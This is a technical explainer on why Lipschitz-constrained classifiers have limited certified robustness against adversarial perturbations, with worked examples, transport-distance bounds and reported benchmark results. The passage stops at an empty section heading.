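# Why Lipschitz-constrained classifiers fail against adversaries with a large enough budget

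## Lipschitz constants, margins, budgets and transport distance

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed number of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and researchers have known for more than a decade how to flip a network's answer with a change to the input too small for a person to see. One defence limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. This limit is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century mathematician at Bonn. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how he used it to settle when a differential equation has exactly one solution. If a classifier has a known limit of this kind, we can prove that each input has a distance around it within which no change alters the answer, unless the classifier's top classes are exactly tied on that input.

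If a classifier gives at least two different answers, every input is a finite distance from some input with a different answer. An adversary whose budget covers that distance can change the answer, however small the classifier's Lipschitz constant. Only a classifier that gives every input the same answer avoids this, and such a classifier is useless. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that constant functions become the best solution for their own training method when the user demands an extremely large protected distance. The remaining questions are how large the adversary's budget must be and what the failure amounts to.

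### Scores, adversaries and budgets

A classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, typically computes a single score f(x) from the input x and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With more classes, it computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The scores vary continuously with the input, but the answer jumps from one class to another. Brau and colleagues point out that, because of these jumps, no classifier with more than one answer can itself satisfy a Lipschitz condition. "Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier whose scores satisfy one.

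The running example is simple enough that every quantity can be checked by hand. Its inputs are single numbers, distributed uniformly between 1 and 3 for class +1 and between −3 and −1 for class −1. The two classes are equally common. The classifier uses the score f(x) = x and gets every example right.

The adversary is whoever or whatever changes the inputs. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attackers on machine learning by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a Lipschitz guarantee, the adversary's goal is to change the classifier's answer, and its capability is to alter the input before it reaches the classifier. The adversary's knowledge doesn't matter, because the guarantee covers every change below a certain size, whether the change is random or chosen by someone with a full copy of the network.

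Size is usually measured with a norm, a rule that assigns a length to a list of numbers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines the commonly used p-norms, which raise the absolute value of each entry to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root. With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean length. With p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute values, and as p goes to infinity it approaches the largest absolute value. If an adversary changes 100 pixels of an image by 0.1 each, the change has length 10 in the 1-norm, 1 in the Euclidean norm and 0.1 in the maximum norm. Below, ‖v‖ means the Euclidean length of v unless another norm is named.

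A budget is the limit on how far the adversary may move inputs, under a stated measure of distance. *Monge blunts Bayes* (Cranko, Menon and colleagues, 2018) uses the word in this sense for the bound on the length of the change that an adversary may add to an input. This is a per-example budget, since it applies to each input separately. An average budget limits only the mean movement over all inputs. In the small example, an adversary with a per-example budget of 1 can shift each input by at most 1. With an average budget of 1, it can leave three quarters of the inputs where they are and move the remaining quarter by 4, which is enough to move any input of one class into the region of the other.

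### The Lipschitz constant and the certified radius

A function f is K-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, loosely describe K as a bound on the slope. If the input moves by ε, the output moves by at most Kε. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant, and any larger number is a valid but weaker bound. For example, f(x) = x has slope 1 everywhere, so K = 1. Since K compares a distance between outputs with a distance between inputs, its value depends on the norm chosen for each.

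The second ingredient is the margin, the lead of the winning class's score over the next highest. With two classes and a single score it is just |f(x)|, the distance of the score from zero. (Tsuzuku and colleagues measure the lead of the *true* class instead, so that their margin turns negative when the classifier errs.)

Margin and constant together give the guarantee. Let f be a K-Lipschitz score for two classes, let f(x) be positive, and let the adversary add any change δ with ‖δ‖ < f(x)/K. Then:

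1. By the Lipschitz condition, f(x + δ) differs from f(x) by at most K‖δ‖.
2. By the choice of δ, K‖δ‖ is less than f(x).
3. So f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − K‖δ‖ > 0, and the answer is still +1.

For a negative score, the same argument holds with the signs reversed. The certified radius of x is |f(x)|/K. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) states the result for K = 1, where the radius is |f(x)|.

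In the small example, the input 1 has certified radius 1, the input 3 has certified radius 3, and the average over either class is 2. These radii are exact, because moving the input 1 by slightly more than 1 takes it below zero and flips the answer. In general, the certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with another answer. The two are equal when the score falls as steeply as K permits all the way to the boundary, and the certified radius is smaller when the score falls more slowly. For example, if the score is capped at 1 and −1, the answers and K stay the same, but the input 3 now has score 1 and therefore certified radius 1, although the boundary is still 3 away.

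Brau and colleagues distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A network may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, and valid certificates may cover radii too small to give any protection. They also caution that a certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within the radius, so a classifier that is wrong at x stays wrong throughout it. The usual summary measure, certified robust accuracy at radius r, is therefore the share of test examples that the classifier gets right and for which the certified radius is at least r. In the small example it is 100 per cent at r = 1, 50 per cent at r = 2, and zero for any r above 3.

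With more than two classes, the certificate includes a factor of √2. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that if the whole score vector is K-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, no perturbation shorter than margin/(√2·K) can change a correct answer. The winning class's lead over a rival is the difference between two entries of the score vector. If the vector moves by a length s, the lead shrinks most when the winner's score drops by s/√2 and the rival's rises by s/√2, which reduces the lead by √2·s. A perturbation δ moves the vector by at most K‖δ‖, so the winner stays ahead as long as √2·K‖δ‖ is below the margin. Luo and colleagues prove the same for every p-norm, with 2 to the power 1 − 1/p in place of √2. This factor is 1 in the 1-norm and 2 in the maximum norm, where the winner's score can drop by the full s while the rival's rises by s.

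The two-class and multi-class certificates are consistent despite the √2, but the multi-class formula depends on how the scores are laid out. The small example can be written with two scores, x/2 for class +1 and −x/2 for class −1. At a positive input x, the margin is x and the pair of scores has Lipschitz constant 1/√2, so the certified radius is x, as before. The scores x and 0 give the same predictions and the same margin, but the pair's Lipschitz constant is 1, so the formula gives a radius of only x/√2, about 0.71x. Tsuzuku and colleagues offer a second version of their certificate that works directly with the difference between two classes' scores, and such a calculation recovers the full radius here.

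### How designers make a network Lipschitz

A neural network is a chain of functions, called layers. If the first layer stretches distances by at most K₁ and the second by at most K₂, then the two in sequence stretch them by at most K₁·K₂, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the network's constant. Most layers are either linear maps, which multiply the input by a matrix of learned weights and add a fixed vector, or activation functions, which act on each number separately. Adding a fixed vector doesn't change distances, so the Lipschitz constant of a linear map is the spectral norm of its matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network therefore has a constant of at most 1 if every matrix has a spectral norm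 of at most 1.

Orthogonal matrices are the favourite means to this end, since they rotate or reflect vectors and leave every length as it was. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where the constraint enters:

- Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as a weight matrix departs from orthogonality. In practice it gets the matrices close to orthogonal without quite enforcing it.
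- Parameterisation leaves the learned numbers free and passes them through a fixed formula whose result always has spectral norm 1 or less. One such formula divides a matrix by its own spectral norm.
- Manifold optimisation starts from orthogonal matrices and changes the update rule of training so that each step leads to another orthogonal matrix.

The attention layer, used in transformers and hence in current language models, multiplies the input by quantities that depend on the input, and it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Designers must replace it with a modified layer before the product rule applies.

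The product of layer constants takes little computation and is always a valid upper bound, but it can be far above the network's real constant, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. In an example from Huster and colleagues, the function |x| has slope 1 or −1 away from zero, so its constant is 1. A small ReLU network computes it by forming x and −x, setting whichever is negative to zero, and adding the two. In the maximum norm, the layer constants multiply to 2, and Huster and colleagues prove that no arrangement of linear and ReLU layers can compute |x| with a smaller product.

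In large networks the gap can be much wider. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their layer-by-layer bound for an ordinarily trained network with an estimate of the network's actual constant, and found the bound about 40 times too high. Replacing the global constant with one computed near each input gained only a factor of about 1.13, and a further factor of 1.82 separated that result from the smallest successful attack they found. They estimated the actual constants from the steepest slopes they could locate, which may miss steeper ones, so the figure of 40 may be somewhat inflated. Even so, most of the slack comes from multiplying the layers' bounds together. Overestimating K leaves a certificate valid but shrinks the certified radius, here by a factor of about 40. How large a radius purpose-built networks can certify has to be measured experimentally.

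### Why the constant alone means nothing

A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself make a classifier safe, though people often speak of "1-Lipschitz networks" as if it did. Béthune and colleagues show this with a short argument. Any unconstrained network g of the standard kind has some finite Lipschitz constant L, usually unknown. Dividing all its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network. Since dividing every score by the same positive number does not change which is highest, the new network gives the same answer as g on every input, and any attack that fools g also fools the new network at the same distance.

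The small example shows what rescaling leaves alone and what it does not:

| Score | Lipschitz constant K | Margin at x = 3 | Certified radius at x = 3 | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10x | 10 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| x, cut off at 1 and −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the score by 10 multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant K by 10, so their ratio doesn't change. The first and last rows both have K = 1, but their certified radii differ by a factor of three. Only the margin divided by K indicates how large an adversarial budget the classifier is certified to withstand.

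In the same paper, Béthune and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories, with random ones and trained a 1-Lipschitz network on the result. The network reached 99.96 per cent accuracy. To do that it had to memorise the random labels, which takes an extremely convoluted boundary between the classes. The Lipschitz constraint allows such a boundary because it limits only how steep the scores are and leaves the shape of the boundary free.

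Imposing K = 1 helps a designer mainly because K is then known. For an unconstrained network, the exact constant is NP-hard to compute, meaning that no known method finds it in reasonable time for large networks, and the easily computed product bound is usually too loose to give a useful certificate. When the constant is known, one ordinary evaluation of the network is enough to turn its margin into a certified radius. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins can still produce certified radii that are correct but close to zero, so training objectives in this field reward a large lead for the right class. A large lead is just as uninformative if the constant is unknown, because the lead may disappear within a short distance of the input.

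### Transport distance between the classes

So far the adversary has moved one input at a time. An adversary can also act on a whole population of inputs, and measuring that requires a distance between distributions. Let P and N be the distributions of inputs in classes +1 and −1, respectively.

The idea goes back to a 1781 memoir by Gaspard Monge, who asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least effort. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) gives a modern account. In Monge's version, all the sand at a given spot must go to one destination, so sometimes no plan exists. For example, if all the sand sits at 0 and the ditch has two equal holes, at −1 and 1, half the sand must go to each hole. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich allowed such splitting. His plans are couplings, which are joint distributions of pairs (x, y) where x on its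 own follows P and y on its own follows N. A coupling is like a shipping table with a row for each origin and a column for each destination, where the row totals give P and the column totals give N.

Each coupling has an average distance ‖x − y‖ between its paired points. The transport distance W1(P, N), also called the 1-Wasserstein distance, is the smallest such average over all couplings.

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains that the best coupling on a line matches equal quantiles, pairing the lowest tenth of one distribution with the lowest tenth of the other, and so on upwards. In the small example, this pairs 1 with −3, 2 with −2 and 3 with −1. Every pair is 4 apart, so W1 = 4. All couplings in this example have the same average distance, because every input of class +1 lies to the right of every input of class −1. Pairing 3 with −3, 2 with −2 and 1 with −1, for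 instance, gives distances of 6, 4 and 2, which also average 4, though the longest is now 6 instead of 4.

Transport distance matters for Lipschitz classifiers because of a theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

The transport distance W1(P, N) is the largest amount by which the mean of f over P can exceed the mean of f over N, where f is any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

One half of the result is easy to prove. For any coupling and any 1-Lipschitz f, the difference of the two means equals the average of f(x) − f(y) over the coupled pairs, and each of those terms is at most ‖x − y‖. The difference in means is therefore at most the average distance between coupled pairs. This holds for every coupling, so the difference is at most W1, the smallest such average. It is harder to prove that some 1-Lipschitz function reaches the W1 bound. Chewi and colleagues state the result as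 an equivalence: W1 is at most ε exactly when the means of every 1-Lipschitz function differ by at most ε. For K-Lipschitz functions the bound is K·W1, by the same rescaling argument as before.

The score f(x) = x has mean 2 over class +1 and mean −2 over class −1. The difference is 4, which equals W1, so no 1-Lipschitz score has a larger difference between its class means. Béthune and colleagues interpret W1 as the largest sum of the two classes' average certified radii that a 1-Lipschitz score can attain, if the radius of a misclassified example counts as negative. Here that sum is 2 + 2 = 4.

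A wide gap between the means does not guarantee accuracy, though. Adding 5 to the score leaves the gap at 4 and the function 1-Lipschitz, but every score is now positive, so the classifier assigns all inputs to class +1 and gets half of them wrong. If W1 is small, however, every 1-Lipschitz score must have nearly the same mean on both classes. The transport adversary of Cranko and colleagues relies on this, moving the two classes towards each other until the transport distance between them is small.

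## The largest radius a Lipschitz classifier can guarantee

Certified radii have three limits. The radius at any input cannot exceed the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. The smallest radius certified by a classifier that makes no errors cannot exceed half the distance between the closest points of opposite classes. The average radius, with errors counted as negative, cannot exceed half the transport distance between two equally common classes. A classifier can reach one of these limits and fall far short of another, and one that reaches the limit on the average radius can be little more accurate than guessing.

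### A single input and its distance to the boundary

For any fixed set of answers, using the signed distance function as the score makes the certified radius equal to the distance to the boundary at every input. The function's value at x is the distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. In the small example, the boundary is at 0, so the signed distance function is f(x) = x.

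Béthune and colleagues prove that every signed distance function f is 1-Lipschitz. In Euclidean space, if x and y are on the same side of the boundary, their distances to it differ by at most ‖x − y‖, by the triangle inequality. If they are on opposite sides, the line segment between them crosses the boundary at some point z, so x is at most ‖x − z‖ from the boundary and y is at most ‖z − y‖ from it. Their scores have opposite signs, so they differ by the sum of the two distances to the boundary, which is at most ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − y‖ = ‖x − y‖. Hence K = 1, and the certified radius |f(x)| is exactly the distance from x to the boundary.

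The same score also tells an adversary where to go. Let z now be the boundary point nearest to x. A small step straight towards z shortens the distance by the full length of the step, and no other direction shortens it faster. The gradient ∇f(x), the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase and has the slope as its length, therefore has length 1 and lies along the line through x and z. The single step

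δ = −f(x) · ∇f(x)

lands on z, and a slightly longer step normally crosses to the other side. (The gradient does not exist at inputs with several equally near boundary points, but such inputs fill no volume.) An adversary who knows the score and its gradient thus needs one calculation to find the shortest attack, and wins as soon as the budget exceeds the certified radius.

At input 3 in the small example, the gradient is 1 and the step is −3, which leads to 0. If we cap the score at 1 and −1, the gradient at 3 becomes zero and the formula gives no movement, but an adversary who tries a step of −3.01 still succeeds. Besides shrinking the certificate, capping therefore hides the direction of the attack without making the attack harder.

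Nobody can write down the signed distance function of the most accurate classifier for real images, because its boundary depends on the unknown distribution of the data, but trained networks can come close enough for the gradient step to work well. In *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021) trained a Lipschitz-constrained network to detect eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities, then attacked it with changes of Euclidean length 2. A single gradient step left it with 87.4 per cent accuracy. An attack that repeats many small steps left 88.8 per cent, and a slower search for the smallest successful change left 88.6 per cent, so neither did better than the single step. Against an unconstrained network trained on attacked images, the same three attacks left 90.5, 82.0 and 32.1 per cent. At length 5,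 the slower search left the constrained network with 56.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.0 per cent after the single step, so the network only approximates a signed distance function.

How tight the certificates are depends heavily on training. Béthune and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and varied a setting called the temperature, τ. Training multiplies every score by τ before calculating the loss. With a high τ, even a small lead for the right class gives a low loss, so training has little reason to enlarge it. The table compares the share of test images with a valid certificate and the share that survived a repeated-step attack, at two Euclidean radii. (Image researchers often state radii in 255ths because a pixel usually has 256 brightness levels; 36/255 is about 0.14 and 108/255 about 0.42.)

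| τ | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 36/255 | Attacked at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Attacked at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 52.5% | 2.0% | 38.8% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% | 29.3% | 40.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 39.5% | 29.7% | 35.1% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the certified and attacked figures, since a stronger attack might succeed more often. For τ = 8 at the larger radius, the range is 2 to 39 per cent. For τ = 0.25 it is only about five points wide, but that network is much less accurate without an attack.

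### The least protected input

For a given boundary, the signed distance function is the score that gives the largest certified radii. Increasing them further requires moving the boundary, and moving it away from one class brings it closer to the other. For example, changing the score from x to x − 0.5 increases the certified radius of the input −1 from 1 to 1.5 but reduces that of the input 1 from 1 to 0.5.

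Suppose a and b are the closest points of opposite classes, at distance c from each other, and a classifier gets both right. If it guaranteed a radius above c/2 at each point, their midpoint would lie within both radii and would have to receive both labels. At least one radius is therefore at most c/2. This argument does not use the Lipschitz condition, so the limit applies to every classifier. In the small example, the closest points are −1 and 1, so c = 2 and the limit is 1, which f(x) = x reaches.

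A Lipschitz score can always reach it on a finite dataset. Huster and colleagues prove this with an explicit construction for two classes whose examples are more than c apart, in any p-norm:

- Within c/2 of an example of class +1, let f(x) = 1 − (2/c)·‖x − x⁺‖, where x⁺ is the nearest such example.
- Within c/2 of an example of class −1, let f(x) = −1 + (2/c)·‖x − x⁻‖, with x⁻ defined likewise.
- Everywhere else, let f(x) = 0.

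The graph of f consists of cones, one centred on each example, pointing up for one class and down for the other. Cones of opposite sign cannot overlap, because their centres are more than c apart and each has radius c/2. Every cone has slope 2/c and falls to zero at its edge, so f is 2/c-Lipschitz. Each example has a margin of 1, and dividing this by the Lipschitz constant 2/c gives a certified radius of c/2.

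Huster and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to see how large this radius is on real data. They measured the distance from examples to their nearest neighbour in another class. For at least 95 per cent of the examples, this distance is at least the value c in the table.

| Norm | MNIST: c | MNIST: c/2 | CIFAR-10: c | CIFAR-10: c/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 29.4 | 14.7 | 170.8 | 85.4 |
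| Euclidean | 4.06 | 2.03 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Maximum | 0.980 | 0.490 | 0.392 | 0.196 |

With the other 5 per cent excluded, the construction certifies all the remaining examples at a radius of c/2. Huster and colleagues extend it to ten classes with one score per class. For CIFAR-10 in the Euclidean norm, c/2 is about sixteen times 36/255, the radius at which Béthune and colleagues tested their networks. The closest pairs fall within the excluded 5 per cent, so these figures are not worst-case limits for the full datasets.

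Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for those closest pairs. They call a distribution r-separated if inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and they prove that some classifier is then perfectly accurate even if an adversary moves every input by up to r. For two classes their score is

f(x) = (distance from x to class −1 − distance from x to class +1) / 2r.

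Each of the two distances is 1-Lipschitz in x, so their difference is 2-Lipschitz, and dividing by 2r gives K = 1/r. An input of class +1 is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the other, so its score is at least 1 and its certified radius is at least r. Unlike the construction with cones, this one covers every input the classes can produce, so it would also classify new data correctly.

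On the small example, all these scores certify the worst-placed inputs, 1 and −1, at radius 1, but they differ on the other inputs. The cones certify every input at exactly 1. The score of Yang and colleagues is (x + 1)/2 for x between 1 and 3, so its radii run from 1 to 2 and average 1.5. The signed distance function's radii run from 1 to 3 and average 2. A score that reaches the worst-case limit can therefore still have a lot of room for improvement on other inputs.

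Yang and colleagues used the maximum norm to measure the smallest distance between training images of different classes in each of four datasets. These included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs of animals grouped into nine broad classes.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
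| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

In every dataset, half the smallest distance between training images of different classes is larger than the attack sizes researchers usually test. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is slightly larger. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these datasets at the usual attack sizes.

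A handful of images had to be discarded before the distances between classes were measured. One picture in SVHN appears twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and three pictures in Restricted ImageNet appear both as cats and as dogs. With these duplicates included, the smallest distance is zero, and no classifier can label every example correctly or certify a radius for all of them. The worst-case limit depends only on the closest pair of images with different labels, so a few labelling mistakes among tens of thousands of images can reduce it to zero while barely affecting what a classifier can certify for the rest.

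The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, whereas the theorem needs the separation to hold for every possible image in the classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that closer pairs must be rare if they exist, since they found none between the test and training sets.

### Why existence does not make the classifier learnable

A learner lacks the information to compute Yang and colleagues' score, which requires the distance from any input to the whole of each class, including images nobody has collected. Huster and colleagues' cones need only the training examples, but a new image further than c/2 from all of them gets a score of zero and so is not classified. Huster and colleagues say their function would probably generalise poorly.

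Separation is also a weak property for images. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, the smallest distance between classes fell from 0.212 to 0.125. That is still twice the distance required for an attack size of 0.031, so by the theorem a robust and accurate classifier exists even for random labels, which contain nothing to learn. Béthune and colleagues came close to building one for CIFAR-100 with random labels. Their second network, trained for larger margins, reached 99.8 per cent accuracy on the training images and 91 per cent certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. On new images its accuracy was 1 per cent, the same as guessing among 100 categories, and its certified robust accuracy was zero.

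A standard measure of this freedom is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Béthune and colleagues calculate it for 1-Lipschitz scores that must reach a margin of at least m. Two points with opposite labels need scores at least 2m apart, so the points must also be at least 2m apart, and any set of points spaced that widely can carry any labels. The VC dimension is therefore the largest number of such points that fit in the input space. For inputs between −3 and 3 and a margin of 1, it is four (−3, −1, 1 and 3).

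For images, this number is enormous. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Any two different images made up only of zeros and ones are at least 1 apart in the Euclidean norm, so a 1-Lipschitz score can label all 2³⁰⁷² of them arbitrarily with a margin of 0.5. Béthune and colleagues point out that the VC dimension is finite whenever m is above zero, so such classifiers are formally learnable, meaning that with enough examples their error comes close to the best attainable on any distribution. They add that one can enlarge the network without risk of overfitting if the margin is well chosen. However, the number of examples this guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Natural images may be far easier to learn than the worst case described by the VC dimension, but the Lipschitz condition alone would not explain why, and the explanation would have to come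 from properties of the images.

Experiments with ordinary networks point to the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods that make scores change slowly near the training images, though without certificates. The most robust of these networks withstood a repeated-step attack of size 0.031 on about 91 per cent of its training images and 48.6 per cent of the test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the test figure to 52.3 per cent. When Yang and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the test images, it withstood the attack on 99.99 per cent of them. The design can therefore represent a robust classifier for these images, at least as measured by this attack, but training on the training images alone fails to find it.

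Two years earlier, Huster and colleagues had diagnosed the opposite problem, underfitting. In the networks they trained with a penalty on the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, certificates were about equally poor on training and new images, and extra layers hardly helped. As with |x|, the product bound on their ReLU networks ruled out many functions that the true constant would allow. The random-label experiment of Béthune and colleagues used a different activation function and fitted its training data almost perfectly, so the constraint does not make underfitting unavoidable. Fixing underfitting still does not ensure that the certificates hold on new images.

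### The average over all inputs

If misclassified examples count as having negative radii, an example x with label y contributes y·f(x)/K to the average radius. This quantity is the example's signed certificate, and Béthune and colleagues call its mean over a class that class's mean certifiable robustness.

The average signed certificates of the two classes add up to the difference between the class means of f/K, which is at most W1(P, N) by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. If the classes are equally common, the average over all examples is half that sum, so at most W1(P, N)/2. A classifier that makes no errors has no negative certificates, so its ordinary average radius is also at most W1(P, N)/2.

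In the small example, W1 = 4, so the limit is 2. The score f(x) = x reaches it. This limit is twice the worst-case limit of 1 because most inputs are further from the other class than the closest pair are from each other.

The minus sign for errors is essential. The one-sided score x + 5 has a mean radius of 7 on class +1 and 3 on class −1, so its average would be 5 if errors counted as positive. Counting them as negative lowers the average to (7 − 3)/2 = 2, which is the same as for the score x, even though x + 5 gets half the answers wrong.

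In this case, subtracting 5 again restores full accuracy. Béthune and colleagues show that sometimes no such correction exists. They place 20 points of class +1 at 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 76, and 20 points of class −1 at 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 79. The optimal transport plan moves each point of class +1 to the point of class −1 that lies 3 to its right, so W1 = 3 and the limit on the average is 1.5. A 1-Lipschitz score reaches this limit only if it falls by exactly 3 within every pair. It can rise by at most 1 in the gap of length 1 before the next pair, so each pair's scores are at least 2 lower than those of the pair before.

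Wherever the decision threshold is now set, the points above it are a mixture of both classes, and so are most of the points below it. Béthune and colleagues put the best possible accuracy at 52.5 per cent, or 21 of the 40 points. If the score rises by the full 1 allowed across every gap, 22 points can be classified correctly, or 55 per cent. On either count, the best accuracy approaches 50 per cent as the number of pairs grows. The average certificate stays at 1.5 because a large negative certificate at one point of a pair is outweighed by a positive one at its partner.

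A perfectly accurate Lipschitz classifier exists for these points as well. Its boundary lies halfway between every two neighbours of opposite class. Its signed distance function certifies a radius of 1.5 at each end of the line and 0.5 at the 38 points in between. The average is 0.55, a little over a third of the limit.

The problem also appears on less contrived data. Serrurier and colleagues trained a network to maximise the difference between the class means on two interleaved crescents, a common test problem. They set the decision threshold halfway between the two mean scores. The classes are easy to separate, but their scores overlapped and accuracy was poor, though better than chance. Maximising the difference between means does not specifically train a network to put the closest examples of opposite classes on the correct sides of the threshold.

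To remedy this, Serrurier and colleagues add a hinge term to the objective, λ times the average of max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which penalises every example whose signed score is below 1. They prove that if two equally common classes are more than 2ε apart, the best score with K = 1/ε incurs no hinge penalty. Every example then has a margin of at least 1 and a certified radius of at least ε, so the classifier reaches the worst-case limit. They state the theorem for every λ ≥ 0, but at λ = 0 the objective is the plain difference between means, which fails on the alternating points, so λ must be large enough. On the crescents, the network trained with the hinge term separated the classes almost perfectly.

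The temperature in the CIFAR-10 experiment works similarly. For two classes, the usual loss of an example is approximately log 2 − τ·y·f(x)/2 when τ is small, so minimising it amounts to maximising the mean signed certificate, largely regardless of accuracy. When τ is large, the loss depends mainly on which side of the boundary each example falls. Béthune and colleagues found the same trade-off with ten classes. Lowering τ from 8 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 12 points and raised certified robust accuracy at radius 108/255 from 2.0 to 29.3 per cent. Lowering it further to 0.25 reduced accuracy by another 10 points and raised certified robust accuracy at that radius by less than half a point.

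## The radii that trained Lipschitz networks reach

On CIFAR-10, the distances between classes would allow a classifier to certify 95 per cent of the images at a Euclidean radius of 2.29. Trained networks fall far short of this. In January 2026, a network that beat its predecessors at nearly every radius certified a little over half of the test images at a radius of 0.42.

### Certified accuracy at the standard radii

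That network comes from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which trains Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters (learned numbers). For small images, researchers usually test at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. For ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, *LipNeXt* reports results at radii of 36/255 and 1. The larger radius is customary for randomised smoothing, a rival method that classifies thousands of noisy copies of each input and whose guarantee holds only with high probability. Tiny-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and 200 categories. All figures are percentages of test images.

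| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 | at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100 with generated images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
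| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

The generated images come from a diffusion model, which produces new pictures in the style of the originals. Without these images, an older type of network called AOL does better on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, reaching 49.0 per cent, but its accuracy without attack is only 71.6 per cent.

On CIFAR-10 with generated images, certified accuracy falls by 11 to 13 points with each further 36/255 of radius. At 108/255, the network certifies 60 per cent of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 40 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet. The two ImageNet rows describe different networks, so they don't show how fast one network's share falls. Training for a larger radius lowers accuracy even on unperturbed images, where the network trained for radius 1 is 16 points less accurate than the other.

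These radii allow only small changes to an image. With a budget of 36/255, an adversary can change all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a brightness level each, on a scale from 0 to 255, or change a single value by 36 levels. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so even a budget of 1, spread evenly, changes each by about two thirds of a level. Turning one black pixel white is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, which is larger than any certified radius in the table.

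### Loose certificates and successful attacks

Hu and colleagues report no attacks, so it is unknown for how many of the uncertified images an adversary could change the network's prediction. True robust accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy without attack, so for CIFAR-10 with generated images it is at most 11 percentage points above certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and 37 points above at 108/255.

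In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) did attack their CIFAR-10 networks, using AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. They attacked at a radius of 0.5 but certified at 36/255, so unlike the figures from Béthune and colleagues, the two columns below don't bracket the true value at one radius. Each row is a network they trained with a different Lipschitz constant K.

| K | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 36/255 | Correct under attack at 0.5 |
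|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

The certificates in the last row are clearly loose. The network certifies almost nothing at 0.14, yet a third of the images survive an attack with more than three times that budget. Unless AutoAttack missed many successful changes, most of the network's failure to certify comes from scores that are much less steep near the images than K = 128 permits. The columns show no such discrepancy at K = 4.

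An ordinary network in the same study had 93.0 per cent accuracy without attack and 0.3 per cent under attack. A network trained on attacked images was 61.9 per cent accurate under attack, more than any of the Lipschitz networks, but it has no certificate, and a better attack could lower the figure.

### Trading accuracy for radius

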